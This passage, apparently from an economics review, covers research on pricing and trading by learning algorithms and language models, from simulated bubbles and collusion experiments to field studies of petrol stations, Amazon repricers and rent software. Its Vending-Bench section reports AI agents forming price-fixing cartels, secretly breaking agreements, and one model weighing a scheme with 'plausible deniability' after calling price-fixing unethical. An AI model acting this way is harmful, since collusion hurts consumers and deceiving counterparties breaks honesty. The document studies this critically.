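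With a feedback coefficient of about 0.95, strong extrapolation can drive the price far above 60. Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three periods. The table compares people with some of the models, each in a market where all six participants were of the same type. The average peak prices are calculated from the overpricing the researchers report.

| Participants | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
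|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | – | – |

Five of the 15 models produced bubbles, so a study that tested only one or two could easily have concluded that such models stabilise prices. Bubbles came mainly from models of middling ability. Weaker models were not sophisticated enough at extrapolating price trends, while three of the strongest worked out the underlying value and forecast a price at or near it. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning, which suggests that some additional ability can make a market less stable.

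When asked, o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could identify the experiment from its instructions, an advantage the original participants lacked, though none could report how high the bubbles had gone. So Goldstein's argument that AI agents cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market does not extend to language models. But recognising the experiment did not determine the outcome, since o3 produced bubbles and Gemini-3-Flash did not.

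*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) had models trade instead of only forecasting. In each market, twenty copies of the same model bought and sold shares in an auction over 20 periods. In the prompt, the experimenters told the models that a share was always worth exactly 14 and promised to buy back every share at that price at the end. Even so, average prices across the 14 models tested rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back.

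The models again varied widely. With GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1 70B, the typical gap between price and value was more than 10, while with DeepSeek V3 it was close to zero. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer version of one of the worst performers, also priced the shares almost perfectly. Results from one version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to how the next will behave.

The design of the market also matters. GPT-4o Mini overpriced the asset by an average of 26 per cent in Saxena and colleagues' forecasting market, and its typical error in the auction was about 74 per cent of the share's value. The measures are not identical, and the auction had more participants, but the gap between the results is another reason to doubt that findings from one simulated market will carry over to others.

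The traders in the auction extrapolated recent price changes. After a 10 per cent rise, they expected the return over the next ten periods to be about 4 percentage points higher than they would have otherwise. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. When more traders wanted to buy than to sell, the price tended to rise in the next period, which encouraged the traders to expect further rises.

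Some traders appeared to know that the price was too high. Ouyang and Sui used DeepSeek to score the notes that traders wrote in each round. When the price was above 14, the notes more often described buying an overpriced share to sell it later. Experiments with the prompt provide stronger evidence. Bubbles grew when the prompt encouraged traders to follow trends or buy for resale, and shrank when it discouraged them from doing so.

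### Markets that mix different models

A market made up entirely of cautious models may be stable only because none of them follows trends. Saxena and colleagues tested this by putting six different models in one market. When each model traded only with copies of itself, two always produced bubbles and the other four never did. The mixed market produced bubbles in about half of 50 runs. In 12 per cent of runs, the first 25 periods were fairly calm and the bubble came later.

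The cautious models did not keep forecasting 60 when the price moved away from it. To examine this, Saxena and colleagues placed one Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Each began by forecasting the underlying value, then switched to following the trend. Switching made sense because forecasters earn money for predicting the price rather than the asset's underlying value.

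| Market | Sixth agent's average earnings per period | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen3-14B | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

GPT-5 Mini moved gradually from the underlying value towards the trend, and bubbles formed more slowly. Gemini-3-Flash wrote about how the other participants were forecasting, predicted their next forecasts, and used this to set its own. It earned more than GPT-5 Mini and more than the Qwen agents in its own market, which averaged 388. But bubbles in its market rose and collapsed faster.

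Dou and colleagues write that higher-order beliefs do not influence AI decisions. This fits their Q-learners, which store only estimated payoffs, but Gemini-3-Flash's notes suggest that it does not fit language models. In this market, the agent that predicted the others best earned more by anticipating the bubble than it could have by trading on the asset's underlying value, and its forecasts made the price less stable.

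## Experiments with language models that set prices

A Q-learning seller has to learn by trial and error that rivals retaliate, whereas a language model may act as though they will from the first period, because its training text contains accounts of price wars, cartels and price matching. Experimenters have tested how high language models set prices, which differences between sellers lower prices, and whether prices stay high because the sellers expect retaliation.

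### Two prompts in a two-seller market

Fish and colleagues first tested five models as monopolists. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. It did worse when the researchers erased its notes after every period, finding that price in 6 of 12 runs, compared with all 12 when it kept them.

Two copies of GPT-4 then competed in the logit market for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore. The profit prompt added that the model should avoid actions that undermine profitability, and the sales prompt added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Neither prompt mentioned retaliation, cooperation, or the fact that the rival was a program.

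With the sales prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods and the collusion index was 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked 20 fresh copies with the profit prompt whether pricing below a competitor would typically sell more, all answered yes. The sales prompt therefore added no new information, but its wording apparently changed how much weight the model gave to this effect.

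Wording also affected profits when two models bid repeatedly for an item in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidders reminded that lower bids bring higher profits earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value. Those reminded that higher bids win more often bid roughly the full value and earned 0.6 per cent.

Telling the model to be less patient did not lower prices. Fish and colleagues changed the sales prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which in theory should weaken the threat of retaliation. Prices again averaged 1.69, and the model's plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that discussing the future, even to play it down, made the model give it more attention.

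The August 2026 version of their paper includes runs with GPT-5.2, released two years after the original experiment, at a high reasoning setting. With the profit prompt, prices averaged 1.79 and the collusion index was 0.43. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 throughout would have an index of about 0.89, so prices must have varied widely between runs, rivals or periods. The newer model still charged high prices, but it earned less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt.

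### Whether fear of a price war keeps prices up

Fish and colleagues tested whether notes about price wars affect prices by rewinding each run to a point between periods 2 and 13. They replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it set a price. Over 3,024 trials, these sellers charged an average of 0.039 more than in the original runs, or about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up.

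Erasing the insights could itself have changed prices, but a second set of 4,032 trials helps to rule this out. The researchers made the same changes but inserted a sentence about undercutting the competitor, and prices fell by 0.038. Since they erased the insights in both sets, the difference between the sets most likely comes from what the inserted sentences said.

This is good evidence that a written plan affects the next price, but weaker evidence that the models set high prices in the original runs to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned price wars, though 221 of those were about avoiding one. Inserting such a sentence also raised prices less with the profit prompt (0.020) than with the sales prompt (0.058). Fish and colleagues infer that the profit prompt already disposed the model to avoid price wars, even when its notes did not mention them.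 Another possible explanation is that prices under the profit prompt had less room to rise.

Sellers in the original runs responded to each other only slightly. When a rival's price changed by 0.10, a seller moved its own price in the same direction by about 0.01 with the profit prompt and about 0.002 with the sales prompt. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but a seller making its best short-run reply would have moved by about 0.04. If these sellers expected a price war, they expected rivals to respond more harshly than they themselves did. But averages over everyday price changes may understate the response to a large cut, and the researchers did not force a large cut to test this, whereas Calvano and colleagues had forced one in their experiments with Q-learners.

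### Differences between sellers that bring prices down

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether prices stay high when sellers differ. They used the logit market and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The prompt gave each seller a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. Each condition had 10 runs, which ended after 1,000 periods or once prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods. The researchers repeated some conditions with GPT-5 mini, using five runs for each. The collusion indices below assume that both sellers charged the average price.

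| Two sellers | DeepSeek: price | DeepSeek: index | GPT-5 mini: price | GPT-5 mini: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| One cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 0.36 | 2.09 | 0.83 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0.00 | 1.05 | −1.75 |

With the DeepSeek model, making one seller short-sighted roughly halved the gains from high prices. Hiding the rival's prices from one seller reduced the gains further.

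The GPT-5 mini results are harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues report the same pattern as with DeepSeek, with prices falling from 57 per cent above the competitive level to 36 or 42 per cent when the sellers differed. But two patient copies had priced so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left, so the lower prices probably raised profits from just above the competitive level to near the monopoly level. Two short-sighted copies charged barely more than cost and earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. GPT-5 mini seems to have followed the general direction of its instructions without finding the price that best served them.

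Keppo and colleagues explain the effect of hidden prices with a version of the critical discount factor. If a seller notices its rival's price cut only with probability $\rho$, the rival refrains from cutting if its discount factor is at least

$$\delta^*=\frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^M+\rho\,(\pi^M-\pi^N)}$$

With the logit market's profits, this threshold is 0.39 if the seller notices every price cut, 0.56 if it notices half of them, and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. All three are below the 0.95 in the prompt. A seller that cannot see its rival's price could also detect a large price cut from a drop in its own sales. If the rival made its best cut from the monopoly price, the seller's share of buyers would fall from 36 to 22 per cent.

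Poor detection is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller without price data stayed at 1.60 even when its rival tried higher prices. The rival then settled at 1.55.

Prices were also low when the DeepSeek model faced a trained Q-learner. These pairs never settled, and the lower of their two final prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 when it had not. Keppo and colleagues conclude that Q-learners cannot interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But the experiment does not rule out that prices were low because the Q-learner faced an unfamiliar opponent. Luo and colleagues found that Q-learners do badly at first even against other Q-learners they did not train with.

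A difference in model size barely affected the price. When one seller used a 14-billion-parameter version of the model, prices averaged 1.78, though they took 458 periods to settle instead of 195.

Keppo and colleagues also added more sellers, but compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so this comparison understates how far prices rose above the competitive level in larger markets. The table uses the correct competitive price for each number of sellers.

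| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Rise above it | Periods to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 (lowest final price) | 1.31 | 15% | Not within 1,000 |

Three sellers charged an average of 2.00, the monopoly price for a market of that size. With five sellers, Keppo and colleagues report a rise of only 3 per cent and conclude that collusion fails to emerge. The five sellers did not coordinate on a stable price, but even the lowest of their final prices was, on average, 15 per cent above the competitive level, so they did not compete fully either.

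### Markets that mix four models

Lee studied markets in which the sellers run different companies' models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its company's cheapest model, with reasoning off or set to the minimum, so the results may not apply to the companies' stronger models.

Each market had four sellers. Lee tested 11 compositions: four with a single model, six with two copies each of two models, and one with all four models. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 periods. The table covers the last 50 periods, when the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

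| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
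| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, and Gemini sellers captured an average of 72 per cent. Most of the 20 Gemini runs exceeded that average, but in 4 the price stuck at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. Half the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after sellers repeatedly undercut each other by one cent.

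GPT sellers earned none of the extra profit, although they charged the highest prices. In 14 of 20 runs their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two runs they fell below cost. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to rivals. If every seller moves towards the others' prices and ignores profit, nothing pulls the market towards a particular price. The feedback model described earlier has the same property when its coefficient is 1.

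GPT also made the other models less likely to settle. Of the 100 runs with a GPT seller, 11 settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without one.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The collusion index averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Markets that combined Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek were more collusive than the average of the two single-model markets, while those that combined Claude with DeepSeek were less collusive. None of the seven mixtures had a significant effect in Lee's main test after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the evidence about any particular pair is weak.

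Lee's findings are compatible with those of Keppo and colleagues, who lowered prices by giving sellers different goals or information. When they changed only the size of the model, prices stayed high.

### Why the seller that keeps prices high earns less

Lee attributes the differences between markets to each model's opening price and when it stops adjusting. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then usually fell for about 30 periods, and after that Gemini and Claude rarely changed them. The table shows how often a seller cut its price after a rival newly undercut it.

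| Model | Average opening price | Cut after an undercut, periods 2–30 | Cut after an undercut, later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 51% | 22% |
| Claude | 2.50 | 54% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 63% | 31% |
| GPT | 1.87 | 23% | 30% |

Gemini's high starting point tended to keep prices up across the market, but its rivals profited more. In markets with two sellers of each kind, DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 on average and Gemini sellers 1.85. At those prices, the logit formula gives each DeepSeek seller 25 per cent of buyers and each Gemini seller 20 per cent. A DeepSeek seller makes 7 per cent less on each sale but sells 27 per cent more, so it earns 0.197 per period, while a Gemini seller earns 0.167. In pairs, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. When all four competed, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

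When Fish and colleagues gave one seller the profit prompt and its rival the sales prompt, the seller with the profit prompt similarly charged more and earned less.

Lee compares this to economists' theory of price leadership. In one version, a group of leading firms holds the price up, and smaller firms sell more by pricing just below them. The distribution of profits fits that theory, but the leader may be keeping its price high for a different reason. In the theory, a leader accepts its position because responding would leave it worse off. But a Gemini seller at 1.85 could have raised its profit for that period from 0.167 to 0.187 by matching DeepSeek's 1.79. It might have kept its price because it expected a price war, or because it had stopped adjusting. Its low rate of response to undercuts fits both explanations.

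### Sellers that can exchange messages

In the experiments above, sellers could communicate only through their prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers that all paid the same wholesale price. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one seller wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

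Sellers with no direct channel also matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but it does not report how high the prices were, and sellers with equal costs would also charge matching prices under full competition. Copies of the same model may also pick the same price without anticipating each other. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their shared code the same name. The experiment with a private channel is therefore much clearer evidence of collusion than the one without a direct channel.

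Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives models more freedom in its Vending-Bench 2 simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel on Vending-Bench and raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' May post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors.

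Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form them, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in ten.

In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, and a larger share of them were about coordination, but it finished behind both rivals.

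Newer models have also proposed agreements and then broken them. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of an Arena test of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then charged $2.14 once the others had agreed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 cancelled one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week.

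The instructions may be part of the reason. According to a reference page titled *Andon Labs*, when the company tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it threatened less profitable agents with shutdown in the prompt. If the company kept that threat in later tests, each model had a reason to beat its rivals as well as to earn a profit. That would make breaking an agreement more attractive, because doing so hurts the other sellers. In their prompts, Fish and colleagues and Lee asked only for long-run profit.

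### What a model's stated reasons can prove

In all these experiments, the sellers wrote out their reasoning. Some of it was plainly wrong about the market, though it can look like a record of what each seller expected its rivals to do. In the Gemini markets stuck at 3.00, the sellers described the price as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave. By the logit formula, cutting its price to 1.79 would have raised a seller's profit for that period from 0.03 to 0.54. A threat to return to the competitive price should not have deterred the seller either, since every seller would have earned more at that price. DeepSeek sellers described their prices as tacit collusion even when those prices had settled near the competitive level.

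How often a model mentioned retaliation also did not predict its prices. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of cases and Claude's in 4 per cent, yet the all-Claude markets were far more collusive. DeepSeek may have written about price wars because they were common in its markets.

The models' stated intentions were sometimes unreliable too. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote in a note that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price-fixing agreement that "could pass as 'market stabilization' with plausible deniability".

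The trials in which Fish and colleagues inserted sentences into a note and measured the effect provide stronger evidence. They show that a model acts on a written plan to avoid a price war, but not whether it would have expected a price war without that note, or how severe it expected the war to be. Keppo and colleagues do not claim to have identified the mechanism behind their sellers' prices, and treat the written reasoning only as suggestive.

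Forecasts would measure expectations more directly. All three silent-pricing studies required sellers to give a price and some notes or reasons, but not to predict the rival's next price. Researchers could ask each seller how its rival would respond to a price cut, then force the cut and compare the answer with what the rival did. They could also show a seller a history in which price cuts had gone unpunished. If the seller then predicted less retaliation and lowered its price, expected retaliation would be a likely cause of the original high price.

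## Deployed pricing and trading software: field data and market breakdowns

Researchers who study real markets usually have only posted prices, so they have to infer which sellers use software and what prices would have been without it.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field study concerns German petrol stations, which since 2013 have had to report their price changes to a federal agency almost immediately. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) asked what happened to prices after AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. An earlier version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes the price data, which cover 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The researchers subtracted taxes and the regional wholesale price to get each station's margin, which averaged about 8 cents per litre.

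Stations don't announce what software they use, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the four behaviours the researchers tracked: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each behaviour, a statistical test found the week that best separated an old pattern from a new one. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two behaviours changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

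The changes were moderate. In the 2021 version, which used three habits instead of four, stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine. Stations with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54, which is still slow for software.

Even before they adopted the software, adopters were in denser areas and faced more competition than other stations, so comparing the two groups' margins would mix the effect of the software with the reasons for buying it. Clark and Ershov therefore used instrumental variables, predicting each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology or train staff to use it, and that decision should not depend on conditions at any one station. With this method, they report that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent.

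Margins rose much more at stations with rivals in the same postcode than at stations without local rivals. Better demand forecasts could raise margins without weakening competition, but they should also help stations with no local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted pricing software, in which case they rose by almost 40 per cent.

In two-station markets, the increase took about a year to appear. The table shows the 2021 estimates in cents per litre. For comparison, the average margin was 8.4 cents where neither station adopted.

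| Time since adoption | Change if one station adopted | Change if both adopted |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 7 to 12 months | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Over 12 months | −0.1 | 3.9 |

Only the 3.9-cent increase is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

After both stations adopted pricing software, the chance that one answered the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. Their responses to price rises did not become more frequent. Before adoption, the station that usually charged more undercut its rival on about 10 per cent of days, but afterwards it almost never did. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned from each other that undercutting is unprofitable.

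The timing helps rule out some other explanations. If the programs had failed to learn to compete, margins should have been high from the start. If a difference in speed had raised prices, as in Brown and MacKay's theory, margins should have risen when only one station adopted the software.

### How secure the German result is

The main threat to the causal claim is that a brand's headquarters may have changed its pricing policy in 2017 for reasons unrelated to the software. Its stations' pricing habits and margins would then have changed together, and the change in margins would have been wrongly attributed to the software. The result also depends heavily on the choice of method, because an ordinary comparison that controlled for the same factors found a negligible effect on margins.

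Assad and colleagues checked their method in two ways. When they predicted adoption from local broadband quality, they found similar but somewhat larger effects. They found no effect, as expected, when they used an unrelated brand's adoption rate instead. The broadband check is more useful, since a policy change within one brand would not show up in another brand's adoption rate anyway.

Inferring adoption from how fast stations respond to each other is also somewhat circular. Two managers who began watching each other closely could look like two new users of software. The results held when adoption was inferred only from the number and size of price changes, but a headquarters policy could have changed those too.

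The two-station result also rests on few markets, since both stations adopted the software in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 such markets in the 2021 version. The estimated increase of 3.2 cents has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or 10 to 66 per cent of the usual margin. The estimate for the period after the first year is even less certain, because the data end in 2018 and only early adopters had used the software for more than a year by then.

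### Follow-up evidence from Sweden

Friberg's *Pricing Algorithms* (2025) uses detailed information on which Swedish petrol stations used which algorithms from 2021 to 2023, so it doesn't have to guess who uses software. Only a handful of stations used AI. These stations changed prices much more often after adopting it, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively high prices when demand peaked in the afternoon. The Swedish Competition Authority's *Summary of Conclusions* (2024) similarly found one chain testing AI at a few stations, with no clear sign of higher prices.

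These findings are consistent with the German ones. An isolated AI station had no measurable effect on margins in Germany either, and Sweden had too few AI stations to show what happens when all the local rivals adopt. Friberg also found that in markets with two stations, algorithms responded faster to price cuts than people did, the same change in behaviour that Assad and colleagues observed.

Sweden also shows that sellers can follow each other closely with little or no AI. Three of its four main fuel chains use fixed-rule software from outside suppliers. One chain, Circle K, posts recommended prices on its website, and most of the other large chains follow a change within about an hour. Local prices then drift down as stations respond to nearby rivals, until Circle K's next announcement brings them back up. The Swedish Competition Authority considers this arrangement bad for competition.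 A researcher who saw only the prices might mistake this pattern for the work of learning agents.

Other field evidence is scarce. *AI and collusion*, a March 2026 post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cited only two real-world studies showing cause for concern: the German one and a study of Amazon sellers by the economist Leon Musolff.

### Amazon sellers that restart the cycle

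On Amazon, several sellers often offer the same product on one page. Amazon assigns the main purchase button to one of them, usually the cheapest, and that seller gets most of the sales. Many sellers use repricing software to win the button. The seller typically chooses a minimum price, a maximum price and an amount by which to undercut rivals, and the software sets the price accordingly.

Musolff (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, finds that pricing software can raise or lower prices. Sellers that started using it cut their prices by 17 per cent, and prices in their markets fell by 10 per cent. But some software has a "resetting" strategy, which regularly raises the seller's price to encourage rivals to do the same. When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11 per cent.

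Resetting the price upward works because a program that undercuts its rival by a fixed amount also raises its price when the rival does. Suppose two sellers each pay 18 for a product and have a minimum price of 20. If both only undercut, the price falls to 20 and stays there. If one seller's program instead jumps to 24 whenever it reaches the minimum, the other responds with 23.90, the first with 23.80, and so on until the price is back at 20. The average price is then about 22, so the average margin doubles from 2 to about 4.

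The first seller loses little by resetting its price. It loses sales only until the other program reacts, which may take a few minutes, while the descent from 24 takes 40 price changes. In Musolff's records for one running shoe, Amazon took about four minutes to react and a competing seller took about three. Their prices cycled by about 10 cents every hour and 40 minutes, and the competing seller had a margin of about 35 per cent.

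A single competitor that stays at 20 can spoil this strategy, because the others have to lower their prices again to win sales. This may be why prices rose in markets with few serious competitors. The strategy resembles the exploitation of trained Q-learners described earlier, since the resetting seller profits from a rival's predictable response, but here the price rise can benefit both sellers.

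The main threat to Musolff's estimates is that sellers choose when to start using the software. A seller might buy it because a new rival has arrived, in which case prices would have fallen anyway. A seller might also start resetting when it expects rivals to follow. Musolff's advantage over the German study is that the repricing company's records show when its clients used each rule, though not directly what rules other companies' clients used.

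The long-run danger is less certain than the measured effects. In Musolff's model, each seller chooses the best available rule given the others' rules, and the average price over a cycle reaches the monopoly level. In the data, cycles were still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using repricing software. The prediction also assumes that the available software stays the same, although resetting was a response to earlier software that only undercut competitors' prices.

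### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay tracked prices at the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines. Two changed prices within the hour, one once a day, and two once a week, early on Sunday mornings. The fastest retailers responded quickly to slower rivals' price changes, so they were reacting to competitors as well as to shifts in demand. According to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*, a non-technical account of the research, outside suppliers now offer small sellers similar automatic responses.

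In a letter to the CMA, MacKay and Brown argue that such differences in speed can raise prices without collusion, as in their theory. The data show that retailers differ in speed, but the effect on price is the model's prediction. Fast retailers may also have lower costs, more customers or different goals, so lower prices at these retailers would not isolate the effect of speed. A cleaner test would use a retailer that changed its speed for an unrelated reason, such as a delayed software upgrade, while the rest of its business stayed the same.

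This evidence doesn't depend on whether anyone's software learns. A program that checks a rival's website every hour and charges 5 per cent less would produce the same rapid responses. The slow retailer's managers may have learned instead, by watching what happened after earlier price cuts.

### Rents and the common adviser

Landlords in the United States use software that recommends rents, and the best-known supplier is RealPage. A news story republished by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog describes a 2024 government complaint alleging that RealPage gathered private data from landlords and made it hard for property managers to depart from its recommendations. According to the complaint, one landlord's rents grew 25 per cent within a year after the landlord adopted the software. This is weak evidence that the software caused the increase, because rents nearby may also have been rising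 and the government had reason to pick a striking case.

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim provide more systematic evidence by matching apartment buildings with records of which property managers had adopted pricing software. Users of the software responded more strongly to the market than non-users, raising rents in booms and lowering them in slumps, which could mean that they set prices more efficiently. The researchers then tested whether users' rents were more consistent with landlords maximising their own profits or their joint profits. Joint profit maximisation fitted better, and they estimated that this joint pricing raised rents by about $25 per apartment per month.

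This conclusion depends on estimates of landlords' costs and of how readily tenants switch buildings. If landlords using the software had higher costs than estimated, or tenants were less willing to move, independent pricing could look like coordination. Landlords also chose whether to adopt the software, as petrol stations did.

Even if the estimate is right, it is evidence about a common adviser as much as about independent learning. When two landlords follow one supplier's recommendations, neither has to predict how the other will react. In the logit market, an adviser that set both sellers' prices to maximise joint profit would choose 1.93 immediately, without any learning, retaliation or risk of a price war. An adviser with access to private data can also give each client more information than the client could get from rivals' posted prices.

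The German study has the same ambiguity, since the researchers could not observe which software each station used. Harrington (2024) suggests that petrol stations are likely customers for outside developers, because they change prices several times a day and a better rule could earn them more. If two neighbouring stations bought from the same developer, the 40 per cent increase might reflect shared design instead of two programs learning about each other. Clark and Ershov therefore call for a census of the industry's pricing software, which would let researchers compare neighbours that share a supplier with those that do not.

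### The $23 million book

In April 2011, two Amazon sellers offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fruit fly genetics. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that the more expensive copy cost about $2.2 million and followed the prices for several days. Each day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival then set its own at about 1.2706 times that new price.

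The first seller was probably trying to be slightly cheaper. Eisen's best guess about the second was that it did not own the book and planned to buy the other copy if a customer ordered one. Each rule could make sense on its own, but together they multiplied the price every day by

$$m_1m_2=0.9983\times1.2706\approx1.268$$

If the second seller's price starts at $p_0$, its price after $n$ rounds is

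$$p_n=(m_1m_2)^n\,p_0$$

When the product of the two multipliers is above 1, this price grows without limit from any starting price. Ten rounds multiply it by about 10.8, which takes $2.2 million to the peak of about $23.7 million on 18 April, ten days after Eisen first looked. The table shows how other multipliers would change a starting price of $100.

| First seller's multiplier | Second seller's multiplier | Product | Price after 30 rounds |
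|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 | 1.2706 | 1.268 | $125,000 |
| 0.9983 | 1.0100 | 1.008 | $128 |
| 0.9983 | 0.9983 | 0.997 | $90 |

Since the first seller undercut by only 0.17 per cent, any mark-up above about 0.17 per cent by the second would have made prices escalate. With any number of sellers that each charge a fixed multiple of the previous one's price, prices escalate if the product of the multipliers exceeds one. That product is the feedback coefficient in the model described earlier, and the only resting price is zero.

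The day after the peak, the first seller's price dropped to about $106, presumably because someone had noticed the problem. The second seller's price then fell to about $135, still 1.27 times the first seller's. If neither had changed its rule, the price would have passed $23 million again after 51 more rounds, or just over seven weeks. A maximum price, like those in the repricing software Musolff studied, would have prevented such high prices.

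Neither rule took account of sales or profit. A Q-learning seller that asked $2 million and sold nothing would have lowered its estimate of that price's value and tried another. But learning does not always prevent excessive prices. The prices set by Lee's GPT sellers drifted far above the monopoly level.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5 per cent within minutes and recovered most of that loss soon afterwards. The official account is a joint report from that September by staff of the two federal regulators for securities and futures. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The main events were as follows:

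1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a large fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They seldom hold large positions, and at about 2:41 they began to sell too.
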